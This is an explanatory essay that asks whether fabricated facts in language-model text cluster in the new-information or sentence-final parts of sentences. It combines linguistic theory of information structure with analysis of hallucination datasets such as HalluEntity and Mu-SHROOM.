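# Which Parts of a Sentence Carry the Risk of Fabricated Facts in Language Model Text

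## What is a fabricated fact, and how do linguists divide up a sentence?

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the text so far. Its prose is usually fluent and mostly correct. When it is wrong, the false part can be as small as a year or a surname in an otherwise correct sentence. A fabrication is a specific factual detail that a model states and that is false or unsupported. Most researchers call it a hallucination.

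Whether these few words fall in predictable places is a question about models and also about sentences. Linguists have long studied how sentences arrange what the reader already knows and what the writer is adding, and their work suggests where to look. One sentence will serve as an example throughout:

*Marta Kovel, who trained under a Trieste clockmaker, joined the Lisbon observatory in 1931 and catalogued 412 variable stars.*

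Marta Kovel and her career are invented, but in the examples we will suppose that she lived and left records that someone could check.

### False, or only unsupported

"False or has no support" covers two tests that can give different results. One checks the detail against the world, such as whether Kovel joined the observatory in 1931. The other checks it against a text that the user supplied. Suppose the user asks for a summary of Kovel's obituary. If the obituary doesn't say when Kovel joined and the model adds "in 1931", the source doesn't support the date, even if the observatory's staff register shows that it is right. If the obituary misprints the year as 1913 and the model copies it, the summary matches its source but the year is wrong.

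In studies that score summaries against their source articles, annotators mark whatever the article does not support and need not check other sources. The resulting rate of "hallucination" is therefore not a rate of falsehood. A model writing a summary also has nearly every fact it needs in the article, while a model answering "Who was Marta Kovel?" from memory has only her name, so errors may well fall in different places in the two tasks.

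### Tokens, entropy and the units of error

A model writes in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. "Observatory" may be one token, while a rare surname like "Kovel" probably takes two. Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these next-token probabilities add up to 1. The software then picks one token, often at random in proportion to the probabilities.

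Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over the possible next tokens. It is the sum of −*p* × log₂ *p* over those tokens, in bits, where *p* is each token's probability. If a model gives "stars" a probability of 0.97, "star" 0.02 and "nebulae" 0.01 after "catalogued 412 variable", the entropy is about 0.22 bits, so there is little uncertainty about the next token. If it gives each of the eight years from 1929 to 1936 a probability of 0.125 after "joined the Lisbon observatory in" (treating a year as one token), each year contributes 0.125 × 3 = 0.375. The total is 3 bits, the same uncertainty as three coin tosses. The model will still write a year, and if one of the eight is right, a random pick will be wrong seven times out of eight.

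Entropy does not measure error, though. It is also high where several wordings would work equally well ("joined", "entered", "took a post at"), and a model can assign a probability of 0.97 to the wrong year.

The error rate that researchers report depends on the unit they mark. Some label each token. Others mark spans, which are runs of neighbouring words treated as one error. Others check named entities, which are names of people, places, organisations and works; automatic taggers also count dates and quantities. Others break the text into claims, each of them one checkable statement. If only the year in the Kovel sentence is wrong, the error rate by word is one in 19, or about 5%. By entity, it is one in five (Marta Kovel, Trieste, Lisbon, 1931, 412), or 20%. By claim, it is one in six (she trained under a clockmaker, the clockmaker was in Trieste, she joined the observatory, she did so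 in 1931, she catalogued variable stars, there were 412 of them), or about 17%. A study that scores whole sentences would report 100%. All of these figures are correct, so a reader comparing rates from different studies needs to know which unit each study used.

Claims also make it harder to locate an error within a sentence. If the annotator writes the claim as "Kovel joined the Lisbon observatory in 1931" and marks it false, the label does not show whether the year or the observatory is wrong.

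### What the sentence is about, and what it adds

Linguists use the term *information structure* for the way a speaker packages a message to suit what the listener has in mind at that moment. The idea dates back to at least 1844, when Henri Weil distinguished a sentence's point of departure from its goal. Firbas (1971), in *On the concept of communicative dynamism*, traces his own theory back to Weil by way of Vilém Mathesius, the founder of the Prague School of linguistics. Several of the terms below have had two or three meanings each, and Gundel (1999), in *Topic, Focus, and the Grammar-Pragmatics Interface*, complains of widespread confusion over terminology.

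The easiest pair to understand is topic and comment. The topic is what a sentence is about, and the comment is what is said about the topic. Krifka (2007), in *Basic Notions of Information Structure*, explains them using the linguist Tanya Reinhart's image of a listener who keeps information on file cards. "Aristotle Onassis married Jacqueline Kennedy" and "Jacqueline Kennedy married Aristotle Onassis" report the same event, but the listener files each sentence on the card for its topic, the first under Onassis and the second under Kennedy.

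The topic of a sentence need not be its grammatical subject. In Krifka's example "As for the beans, John ate them", John is the subject and the beans are the topic. In English the topic is often also the subject, and in a biography this may continue for pages, since writers tend to keep the same topic over a long stretch of text.

Given and new concern what the reader already has. Clark and Haviland (1977), in *Comprehension and the Given-New Contract*, describe a tacit agreement: speakers put what they think the listener already knows and accepts into the given part of a sentence, and put what they think the listener does not know into the new part. The listener relies on this. On hearing "It was Percival who piqued the professor", the listener

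1. splits the sentence into given (someone piqued the professor) and new (that someone was Percival),
2. searches memory for a match to the given part, and
3. attaches the new part to what the search turned up.

Clark and Haviland find the new part of a statement by asking which question the statement would answer. The test often allows more than one division. "Olivia kissed Oscar", with normal stress, can answer "Who did Olivia kiss?", "What did Olivia do?" or "What happened?", so the new part may be one word, the verb phrase or the whole sentence.

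Halliday (1967), in *Notes on transitivity and theme in English*, defines information as new if "the speaker presents it as not being recoverable from the preceding discourse", whether or not anyone has mentioned it before. This matters for fabrications because a writer can word a sentence as if everybody already knew that Kovel joined an observatory, even if she never did.

Focus is the part of a sentence that answers the question at issue. Krifka argues that it need not be new information, though many linguists have equated the two. If someone asks "Who stole the cookie, John or Mary?" and the answer is "John stole the cookie", John is the focus even though the question already named him. On Krifka's account, focus signals that alternatives matter to the interpretation, and here the alternatives are the people who might have stolen the cookie. Focus can also be narrower than the comment.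 When "He married her in 1968" answers the question of when Onassis married Kennedy, the comment is everything after "he", but the focus is only "in 1968". The alternatives are other dates, like the eight candidate years in the entropy example. The resemblance is suggestive, but Krifka's alternatives are part of what a sentence means to its listener, while a model's probabilities are a property of a program.

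A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted without asserting it. Krifka describes it as a requirement on the common ground, the information that speaker and listener share, whereas an assertion proposes a change to that information. Listeners often meet the requirement by adding what is missing. "I had to bring my cat to the vet because it was sick" sounds natural even if nobody has mentioned a cat. The same sentence about a gorilla sounds odd, because listeners add only what seems uncontroversial. Clark and Haviland describe the same repair when a story opens with "The old woman died" and the listener, who has no old woman in memory, creates one. They also observe that a speaker can mislead by exploiting the given-new contract, the expectation that speakers present as known only what they think listeners know. Experiments can test whether readers accept false details in this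 way.

### Where the pairs come apart

The topic of a sentence is often given and presupposed, and the comment is often new and in focus. This grouping is useful, but it has exceptions that matter for fabrication.

Gundel separates two kinds of givenness. A thing is referentially given if the listener already has it in mind, and relationally given if it belongs to the part of the sentence that the rest is about. In the exchange "Who called?" "Pat said SHE called", where "she" is Pat, the pronoun is referentially given because the listener has just heard Pat named, but relationally new because it supplies the answer. A thing can also be relationally given but referentially new, as in Krifka's example "A good friend of mine married Britney Spears last year", whose topic is a person the listener has never heard of. Gundel blames much of the confusion in the field on conflating the two kinds,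 and names Knud Lambrecht's 1994 book on information structure as a notable exception.

Even the referential kind comes in grades. In 1981 the linguist Ellen Prince proposed a set of categories that Brown, in *Prosodic Structure and the Given/New Distinction*, summarises, and for which Kruijff-Korbayová (2005), in *Reference and "Activation Status"*, supplies most of the examples here:

- Brand-new: the listener does not know the thing at all ("I bought a dress").
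- Unused: the listener knows it but was not thinking of it ("Chomsky is famous").
- Inferable: the listener can work it out from something already mentioned (a post office, and then "the clerk").
- Evoked: the text has already mentioned it, or it is plain from the situation.

The word "the" does not reliably separate new information from old. Inferable things are new to the conversation but take "the", as old things do, so a University of Edinburgh teaching page, *information structure packaging information*, groups them with old information. Brown's recordings suggest that they also resemble new information. In each of 12 pairs of undergraduates, one student described a diagram for the other to draw without seeing it. The speakers stressed 87% of brand-new items. They introduced inferable items such as "the corner" with full noun phrases, regularly with "the", but mostly stressed them too,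 as they did new items.

Halliday's categories of given and new rest on intonation, which a model's text usually lacks. Brown also warns that long written sentences need not have the simple structure of short spoken units. Annotators must therefore infer given and new from word order, grammar and context, and two careful annotators may disagree.

### New information usually comes late

In a simple English sentence with normal intonation, the strongest stress falls at or near the end, on a word that belongs to the new part. Clark and Haviland conclude that the given part generally comes before the new part. This order helps the listener, they argue, who can start searching memory for the given part before the new part arrives and does not have to hold the new part in mind while searching. Sentences therefore tend to open with definite phrases ("the judge") and leave indefinite ones ("a bribe")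 for later.

Firbas turns this into a scale. Each element has a degree of *communicative dynamism*, the extent to which it pushes the communication forward. In "He was cross", "he" has the least and "cross" the most. Firbas holds that dynamism basically rises steadily from the start of a sentence to its end, but context and meaning also affect it. Context overrides both position and meaning, so anything the reader can recover from earlier text carries little dynamism wherever it stands. Meaning explains why "a girl" has more dynamism than the verb in "A girl came into the room", even though it comes first. The girl is new to the reader, and the person who arrives matters more than the act of arriving.

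Firbas finds the given-before-new pattern strongest in Czech, somewhat weaker in German and considerably weaker in English, where grammar largely fixes the order of subject, verb and object. Halliday calls this order *unmarked*, meaning that speakers use it when they have no special reason not to, and holds that the opening position and givenness vary independently. *Delimiting the Theme of the English Clause* contrasts this view with Firbas's, explaining that for Halliday the opening is the speaker's chosen starting point, while the given is what the listener already has. Most of the theory's support for a risky sentence ending therefore comes from a tendency that is weaker in English than in Czech, the language in which the Prague linguists mainly worked.

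### The Kovel sentence, labelled

Suppose that the user has asked "Who was Marta Kovel?" and the model has replied with the example sentence.

| Words | Label | How the writer presents them |
|---|---|---|
| Marta Kovel | Topic, and also the grammatical subject | Given: the user's question has her name in it |
| who trained under a Trieste clockmaker | Side remark | Uncertain |
| the Lisbon observatory | Presupposed item | The writer takes its existence for granted; that Kovel joined it is new |
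| in 1931 | Date, a circumstance of time | New |
| 412 | Number, within the final focus | New |
| 412 variable stars | Final focus | New |

The side remark is hard to label as given or new. It adds a fact about Kovel without making it the point of the sentence, and the writer may think the reader already knows the fact or may be introducing it without drawing attention to it. In *Extending further and refining Prince's taxonomy of given/new information*, Loock studied such constructions and proposed a category called "indeterminables" for cases where nobody can be certain of the status.

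"The end" can also mean more than one place, because a sentence can contain smaller units with ends of their own. In Halliday's account, a speaker can divide a sentence into several information units, each with its own point of focus, and Firbas treats a subordinate clause as a field with its own rise in dynamism. Read aloud, the Kovel sentence would probably fall into three units, ending in "clockmaker", "1931" and "stars". A study that counts words from the full stop would put the year in the middle of the sentence, even though it comes at the end of its unit.

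The labels also depend on the question. If the user had asked "Which astronomer catalogued 412 variable stars?", the number would be given and the name would be the focus, even though the answer would have the same words in the same order.

### The conjecture

A model can copy the given part of a sentence from the text it is working from. It must supply the new part from what it learned in training, and where it learned little, it can still produce something of the right form, such as a plausible year. Fabrications should therefore be concentrated in the new part. In the reply about Kovel, her name should be fairly safe, while 1931 and 412 should be at risk. This is a conjecture, since none of these linguists was writing about language models. Only labelled errors can test whether a distinction based on readers' knowledge also predicts a model's errors.

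The conjecture needs a more precise definition of "given", as the Lisbon observatory illustrates. The writer treats the observatory as given by presenting it as a real place that the reader can identify. But the user never mentioned it, so the model had to supply it, just as it supplied the year. The observatory should be fairly safe if "given" means presented as known, but as much at risk as anything else in the sentence if it means present in the earlier text. The second meaning fits the reasoning about copying better, and it implies that presupposed details and side remarks can be fabricated as easily as the main point. Copying can also produce errors. If Kovel worked all her life in Coimbra and a user asks why she left Lisbon, the user has put a false detail into the given part, and the model's error will be to repeat it.

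A fair test also needs more than a count of where fabrications occur. All six claims in the example contain information about Kovel that was not in the user's question, so even random errors among them would all be in material the model had to supply. The test should compare how often a checkable detail is wrong when the model had to supply it with how often the same type of detail, such as a year, is wrong when the model could have copied it.

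## Which kinds of words are fabricated most often?

Counting errors by kind of word is a first step towards such a test. The most detailed count available comes from HalluEntity, a dataset introduced in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) to study whether a model's uncertainty can reveal its errors. The dataset contains 157 ChatGPT biographies, labelled piece by piece. Numbers were wrong most often, at 36.2%, and prepositions much less often, at 11.7%. The texts date from 2023, and *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) identifies the model as GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. The labelling rules also produce part of the pattern, so they need to be examined before the rates.

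### From false claims to false words

Yeh and colleagues did not fact-check the biographies themselves. They took them from FActScore, a 2023 dataset that came with a list of claims for each biography and a label showing whether the person's Wikipedia page supported each claim. To find the words at fault, they carried the labels over to the text by a set of rules:

1. Group the words into units of meaning, such as "strategic thinking" or "March 9, 1941".
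2. Where two claims have the same form, compare them. ChatGPT wrote that a man was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia. The claim about the date was true and the claim about the town was false, so "March 9, 1941" gets a true label and "Ramos Mejia" a false one.
3. Where no similar claim exists, put the false label on the most informative words and mark the rest true.
4. Mark neutral words such as "he", "in" and "on" true, along with anything the compared claims have in common, such as "was born".

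OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rules, and the researchers checked and corrected its labels. This produced 18,785 units, averaging 1.63 words each, of which 15% were false. Yeh and colleagues call every unit an "entity", even "is" and "acting career", so readers may confuse these units with named entities.

A detail labeled false may therefore be true but unsupported by the person's Wikipedia page. The label also covers the 8.3% of claims that FActScore had marked as irrelevant to the person.

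### The rates

Yeh and colleagues next used the program spaCy to tag each word with its part of speech, and counted how many words of each kind were in false units. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

| Kind of word | Share of all words | How often wrong | Wrong words per 1,000 words of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 4.4% | 36.2% | 16 |
| Common nouns | 17.5% | 33.6% | 59 |
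| Proper nouns | 18.3% | 30.9% | 57 |
| Adjectives | 7.1% | 28.9% | 21 |
| Prepositions | 15.1% | 11.7% | 18 |

Numbers have a higher error rate than common nouns, but the difference of 2.6 percentage points could be chance. The dataset has roughly 30,600 words (18,785 × 1.63), of which about 1,350 are numbers and 5,400 are common nouns. If every word were an independent observation, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.9 points. The real margin is wider because errors cluster within biographies, since a model with little information about someone tends to get many things wrong about them.

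Full dates probably also raise the rate for numbers. "March 9, 1941" is one unit containing two numbers, so if ChatGPT gets only the day wrong, both numbers count as wrong.

The rate for common nouns is more surprising, since warnings about fabrication usually concern names, dates and references. In one worked example that the researchers gave GPT-4o, ChatGPT had called Marianne McAndrew "an American actress and singer". According to the claim labels, "actress" was right, but "American" and "singer" were wrong. A checker who looked only at names and dates would miss "singer".

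The contrast is sharper between named entities and other words. Words outside named entities were wrong 18.2% of the time. Yeh and colleagues report nearly double that rate for named entities, often above 30%. Names of people were the exception, with the lowest rate of any entity type, 13.4%. The researchers attribute this to the prompt, which had already given ChatGPT the person's name.

This fits the conjecture about copied and supplied material, but the 13.4% combines the two. It covers the subject's own name, which ChatGPT could copy, and the names of spouses, teachers and colleagues, which it had to supply. Yeh and colleagues do not report the split. If half of the words in people's names belonged to the subject and were never wrong, the other half would be wrong 26.8% of the time, not far below the rate for proper nouns in general. Their rules also make the subject's name less likely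 to be marked false, since nearly every claim repeats it and the fourth rule marks repeated material true.

### A high rate can go with a small share

The rate measures how risky a kind of word is. It does not show where most of the errors are, because some kinds of words are much more common than others. Take 1,000 words from these biographies:

- 738 lie outside named entities. At a rate of 18.2%, about 134 of them are wrong.
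- The other 262 lie inside named entities. If a third of them are wrong, that makes about 87.
- The total is 221 wrong words, and named entities hold 87 of them, or 39%.

Words in named entities are nearly twice as likely to be fabricated as other words, but they account for only about four in ten fabricated words.

The calculation assumes that a third of the words in named entities are wrong, because Yeh and colleagues give no exact average. If 30% were wrong, the share would be 37%, and if the error rate were exactly double the rate outside named entities, the share would be 42%. People's names, which are common in biographies and have a low error rate, may pull the average down.

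The paper also gives two different figures for the share of the text in named entities. It places 73.8% of the words outside them, which leaves 26.2% inside, but the next sentence gives their share as "only one-third of the tokens". If a third of the words are in named entities and a third of those are wrong, named entities' share of the errors rises to 48%. Even if they made up a third of the text and were wrong exactly twice as often as other words, they would account for only half of the errors.

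Numbers have the highest error rate in the table but account for only about 7% of the wrong words, fewer than prepositions do. Common nouns account for about 27%, slightly more than proper nouns.

These totals imply that 22% of words are wrong, although only 15% of units are. This is probably because false units are longer, averaging about 2.4 words against 1.5 for true ones. Every word in a false unit counts as wrong, even though some may be correct.

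### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to give separate error rates for names, numbers and dates in the frontier models of late 2026. Most of the newer evidence comes from small models or from studies that categorize errors differently.

The most careful recent labelling is in Arabic, in *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026). Experts wrote 4,000 questions, a quarter each on Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography, and Fanar-1-9B-Instruct, a small model designed for Arabic, answered them. The experts found errors in 1,789 answers and marked 2,419 spans, each of which had to be as short as possible while still identifying the error. Asked which chapter of the Qur'an has two places for prostration, the model correctly named al-Hajj but gave the verses as 18 and 29. The second verse should be 77, so the experts marked only "29".

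Bekhouche and colleagues classed 58.9% of the spans as factual contradictions, where the answer replaces the right value with a wrong one. This class has eight subtypes, including wrong names, dates, numbers and places, as well as wrong roles, causes and definitions. Bekhouche and colleagues do not report how often each subtype occurs, so their corpus cannot yet be used to test the ranking in HalluEntity. Only 11.1% of the spans were fabrications in their narrower sense, meaning people, sources, events or explanations that the model had made up.

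The mix of error types also varied greatly by subject. Factual contradictions made up 92.6% of the marked errors in science. In Islamic knowledge, 60.9% of the errors were problems with evidence, such as a claim tied to the wrong verse or scholar. A ranking of risky words from one subject may therefore not hold in another, and HalluEntity contains only biographies.

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *AraHalluEval*, come closest to separating name errors from number errors across several models. They put 300 Arabic questions to 12 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, and two native speakers labelled each answer. Their "value" errors are wrong dates, ages and time references. Across all the models, value errors outnumbered name errors, but both were less common than factual contradictions and overly generic answers. The Arabic model Allam made 24 value errors and 8 name errors per 100 answers,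 and Fanar made 23 and 12. Jais, another Arabic model, made slightly more name errors (14) than value errors (10).

These figures are errors per answer, so they do not show how risky a date is compared with a name. If the questions require dates more often than names, there will be more errors in dates even if the model gets both wrong at the same rate.

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) covers real conversations with 25 models. Mathematical and number problems tied with dates, time and calendar information for the highest error rate, at 60% each. But the study sorts errors by what the user asked about, and miscalculating a sum is different from inventing the year that someone joined an observatory.

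*PhantomBench* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for dates. It tests models with questions about things that do not exist, so any specific answer is invented. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, invented a date 1.4% of the time, a place 4.0% and a meaning 13.8%. Mistral 7B invented all three far more often, but its rate for dates (23.7%) was again well below its rates for places (38.5%) and meanings (50.5%). A model can easily decline to answer a question that asks only for a date, but declining is harder in the middle of a biography, when the sentence has already reached "joined the observatory in". The two results can therefore both be right, but *PhantomBench* is evidence against the idea that models are always most likely to invent numbers.

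### How the labelling rules shape the results

A preposition is rarely false on its own, though it can be. If Marta Kovel joined the observatory in 1929, changing "before 1931" to "in 1931" makes a true statement false. But a fact-checker usually has nothing to check in a word like "in" or "of", and the rules for HalluEntity mark such words true by default. The 11.7% rate for prepositions must therefore come mostly from those inside longer false units. One of the worked examples treats "his roles in soap operas" as a single unit, so if that phrase were false, "in" would count as a wrong word.

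The third rule biases the labels in the same direction. When the claims don't show which words are wrong, it assigns the false label to the most informative ones, which are nearly always nouns, names or numbers. The instructions therefore account for some of the contrast between these words and prepositions.

The comparison between named entities and all other words has the same problem, because the other words include "the", "is" and "and". The near-doubling disappears in a fairer comparison, between names and other words that can be false. Common nouns were wrong 33.6% of the time and proper nouns 30.9%. Proper nouns include the subject's own name, which lowers their rate, so common and proper nouns are probably about equally risky when the model has to supply them.

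Studies that label only entities have a more basic limitation, since they cannot find errors anywhere else. Obeso and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet pick out names, dates, citations and similar items in long answers and check each one by searching the web. They chose entities because these have clear boundaries, and because they expect most false claims to contain a fabricated or misused entity, though "singer" is a counterexample. They also asked the models for as many specific details as possible, such as names, numbers and dates, which would make these details more common than in ordinary answers. In a test on texts with planted errors, their labeling system found 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities.

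The researchers acknowledge that entities are hard to separate from the surrounding text. In a legal example, their system flagged the fabricated detail "at his residence in San Diego", which includes more than a name.

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* that numbers and dates have the highest error rates of all entity types, which seems to support HalluEntity. But they too used FActScore, so the two results may not be independent, and they do not name the models that made the errors. Their method also counts every entity in a false claim as an error. If "Kovel joined the Lisbon observatory in 1931" is false because of the year, Kovel and Lisbon count as errors along with 1931.

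Qiu and colleagues found this pattern and then built a benchmark based on it. They took correct Wikipedia passages, tagged the entities and had language models alter a sample of them. Good results on these passages mainly show that a detector can find altered names, numbers and dates.

Alansari and Luqman (2026) write in *HalluScore* that names and numbers had most often triggered errors in their earlier Arabic study, although both had ranked below contradictions and generic answers in that study. They then asked the question writers for a new benchmark to focus on names and numbers, among other things. They kept the questions that models tended to get wrong and later added some untested ones. If models make many errors with names and numbers on this benchmark, that will partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions.

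### Annotators disagree about where an error ends

Counting wrong words also requires deciding where each error starts and stops, because marked errors are usually longer than one word. In the Arabic corpus, the median span is six words and only 8.1% of spans are single words, even though the annotators aimed for the shortest adequate span. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives similar figures for RAGTruth, a large collection of answers that models wrote from supplied documents. Its 13,277 spans have a median length of five tokens, and 10.5% are a single token.

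Suppose again that Kovel joined the observatory in 1929 and the rest of the example sentence is right. Three sensible annotators could each mark a different span as the error. The table shows how often each kind of word in the sentence would then count as wrong.

| Marked span | Numbers | Prepositions | Proper nouns | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1931" | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
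| "in 1931" | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| "joined the Lisbon observatory in 1931" | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 3 |

The result for numbers is the same in every row, while the result for prepositions goes from none to half.

Real annotators often differ in this way. The best evidence comes from Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition in which programs had to find the false spans in model answers in 14 languages (*keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, 2025). The organisers kept each annotator's marks, and Belikova and Rykov (2026) reanalysed the English test set in *Mycelium*. That set has 154 answers and 1,665 sets of marks, or about 11 annotators per answer.

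Belikova and Rykov compared pairs of annotators who had both marked text in the same answer, but not exactly the same text. In 22.3% of these 6,280 pairs, one annotator's marks lay inside the other's, as "1931" lies inside "in 1931". These annotators probably agreed about the error and differed only about how much of the phrase to mark. In the other pairs, the marks overlapped only partly, did not overlap, or were split into different numbers of pieces, so some of those annotators may have marked different errors.

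They also scored each annotator against the text that a majority of the others had marked. The score, called F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the annotator's marked text that the majority also marked with the share of the majority's marked text that the annotator also marked. The average was 0.288 when only identical spans counted as a match and 0.653 when every shared character counted. If an annotator marked "1931" and the majority marked "in 1931", the first method would give 0 and the second 0.73. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from requiring identical boundaries, though a good deal of real disagreement remains even under the more lenient score.

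Any count by word class will therefore depend on how researchers combine the annotators' marks. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes two sets of labels in the competition, one with everything that at least one annotator marked and the other with only what more than half marked. The first set must contain more text, and much of the extra text is probably prepositions, articles and verbs around the central error.

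Agreement in the Arabic corpus was much higher, at 0.88 measured by shared characters, but the reviewers were checking spans that an expert had already marked, which makes agreement easier than starting from unmarked text. Annotators can also disagree about whether there is an error at all. In an earlier competition, *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), five people judged each output, and the organisers concluded that there was no consensus on what counted as a hallucination.

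### Which differences hold up

The gap between prepositions and content words (nouns, names, numbers and adjectives) would probably appear under any reasonable labelling scheme, but it is almost self-evident because content words carry the details that can be false. The exact figure of 11.7% means little because it depends on how long the false units are.

The differences among content words are modest. The four kinds in HalluEntity were wrong 28.9% to 36.2% of the time, and disagreement about boundaries could easily change their order. Numbers and dates may be somewhat riskier than names. HalluEntity, Qiu and colleagues, and most of the Arabic figures suggest this, but the first two share a source and the Arabic figures measure errors per answer. A fair comparison would leave out names that the model could copy from the prompt, which might eliminate the difference.

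The low rate for people's names is the result most relevant to given and new information. It is probably genuine, because a model is unlikely to change a name that the user has just typed. Measuring the effect properly would require comparing the rate for the subject's name with the rate for all other names in the same biographies. The HalluEntity labels should already allow this comparison, although the result would still describe a model from 2023.

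## Does the risk rise towards the end of a sentence?

The risk rises towards the end of a sentence in the ChatGPT biographies of HalluEntity, where Yeh and colleagues found that 9% of the first six words were wrong, compared with 25% of the words in the middle and 36% of the last six. No other study appears to have counted fabrications by their position in the sentence, either in newer models or in languages other than English.

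New information tends to come late in English sentences, so if the conjecture about new information is right, the risk should rise towards the end. But the risk would also rise if dates and numbers happened to come near the end, if sentences began with words that can hardly be wrong, or if one error led to another.

### What the three percentages measure

Divided this way, the Kovel sentence has three parts: "Marta Kovel, who trained under a", "Trieste clockmaker, joined the Lisbon observatory in", and "1931 and catalogued 412 variable stars". Both numbers are in the last part, but 1931 is its first word and would count as part of the middle if the model had written "later catalogued".

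The percentages are error rates, so the number of errors in each part of a sentence also depends on how many words that part contains. At these rates, a 19-word sentence would have on average 0.5 wrong words among the first six, 1.8 in the middle and 2.2 among the last six, so about half would be at the end. In a 30-word sentence, the middle would have 4.5 and the end still 2.2. The middle has more errors than the end in sentences of 21 words or more.

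In sentences with fewer than 12 words, the first six and last six words overlap. "Marta Kovel joined the Lisbon observatory in 1931" has eight words, and "joined the Lisbon observatory" belongs to both ends. Yeh and colleagues do not explain how they handled these sentences. Counting the shared words twice would bring the two rates closer together and understate the rise. Assigning them to the opening would leave only "in 1931" at the end, which could overstate the rise.

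A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Some biographies have far more errors than others, but a bad one raises the rates at both ends, because every sentence of at least 12 words contributes six words to each. The middle rate is less comparable because most of its words come from long sentences.

### Risky words come late, and safe words come first

English sentences usually put the subject first, then the verb, then objects, places and dates. Names, dates and numbers may therefore come late for purely grammatical reasons. If grammar were the whole explanation, a year would be wrong equally often wherever it appeared in the sentence. These kinds of words are also prominent in data from the Mu-SHROOM competition, where most of the fabricated words were numbers, proper nouns and nouns, according to *TUM-MiKaNi at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025).

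Openings could also be unusually safe because many sentences in a biography begin with a pronoun or the name that the user typed. The HalluEntity labelling rules add to this effect by marking neutral and repeated words as true. In "He was born on March 9", the rules would mark four of the six words as true whatever the facts were. If this explanation is right, the rate should be low at the start and level afterwards, and sentences that open differently, such as with a date, should not have the low start.

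A rough calculation shows how much of the rise these two explanations account for. Each word in the Kovel sentence gets the HalluEntity error rate for its class, such as 36.2% for "1931" and 11.7% for "under". Verbs, articles and the other remaining classes get 13%, the average implied by the overall totals. The second row of the table gives the result for each part of the sentence. The third row assumes that ChatGPT never gets the subject's name wrong.

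| | First six words | Middle | Last six words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured in HalluEntity | 9% | 25% | 36% |
| Kovel sentence, by word class | 19% | 24% | 27% |
| Kovel sentence, if her own name is never wrong | 8% | 24% | 27% |

Word class and a safe name are enough to produce the low rate at the start of the sentence and the rate in the middle, but the rate they produce at the end is 9 points too low. The close match in the first two columns is partly luck, since another sentence would give different figures. The shortfall at the end depends less on the choice of sentence. Numbers were the riskiest class, at 36.2%, so word class alone could produce a rate of 36% only if nearly all of the last six words were numbers.

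Long phrases may explain part of the shortfall. In *Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences*, Tur, Kamath and Reddy (2025) compared the probabilities that models assign to two orders of the same sentence, such as "I met the tall man selling water at the park" and "I met at the park the tall man selling water". The longer a phrase was, the more the models favoured putting it late, as people do. The exception was sentences with a movable particle, like "looked up her question" and "looked her question up". HalluEntity counts every word in a false unit as wrong, so long false units at the ends of sentences would raise the rate there. If so, the rise should shrink when researchers count each false unit once.

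### New information comes last

If new information makes the end of a sentence risky, the risk should follow new information wherever it appears. A name that the model has to supply should be risky even as the first word, and there should be little risk in ending a sentence with a year repeated from the question. Within a long sentence, the risk should rise and fall rather than climb steadily. In the Kovel sentence, it should peak near "clockmaker", "1931" and "stars", where the three information units end. Dividing the sentence into three broad parts is too coarse to show these peaks.

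The explanation also requires that models put given information first, and nobody seems to have counted how often they do. The indirect evidence mostly supports it. Terčon and Dobrovoljc (2025), in *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text*, surveyed 44 studies and report that machine-written English and Spanish follow subject-verb-object order very consistently, while human writers vary more. The subject in a biography is usually the person, so models would put the person's name, which is given information, first even more regularly than human writers do. Of the 44 studies, 25 used GPT-3.5, which makes the survey weaker evidence about current models, but GPT-3.5 is also the model behind HalluEntity.

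Models also seem to treat the end of a sentence as the likely focus. *What to Predict?* (2025) tested which part of a sentence people and models predicted a later contrast would refer to. Sentence structure affected both, and when people heard the sentences, they paid more attention to the last element. The models showed a larger effect than people and relied more on word order. These results show how models process sentences they are given, and models may not arrange their own sentences the same way.

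Researchers could directly test whether a language model favors putting given information before new information. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) describes suitable materials, in which somebody gives or sends a thing to a recipient. An introductory sentence mentions either the thing or the recipient, which makes that item given. Researchers could then check whether the model assigns a higher probability to the order with the given item first. Children and adults both prefer that order when they produce such sentences, according to an experiment that the paper cites. For free text, annotators would have to label each phrase as given or new, which is difficult.

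### One error can cause the next

A wrong word changes what the model is likely to write after it. *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* reproduces a Mu-SHROOM question about when Cape Verde first took part in the Summer Olympics. The model answered "in 2000 in Sydney, Australia", but the correct answer is 1996, in Atlanta. Once the model had written 2000, Sydney was the natural continuation, because the 2000 Games took place there. An annotator who checks each detail will find two errors or one long one, even though the model made only one mistake.

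This could produce the whole rise even if new information and word class had no effect. Suppose that each block of six words has a 9% chance of going wrong by itself, and that everything after an error is also wrong. In an 18-word sentence, the three blocks would be wrong 9%, 17% and 25% of the time. In a 30-word sentence, the rate would be 9% for the first block, 24% on average for the middle three and 38% for the last, which is very close to the HalluEntity figures. The second assumption is too strong, though, because words after an error are often right. In the biography of Marianne McAndrew, "American" was wrong but the next word, "actress", was right.

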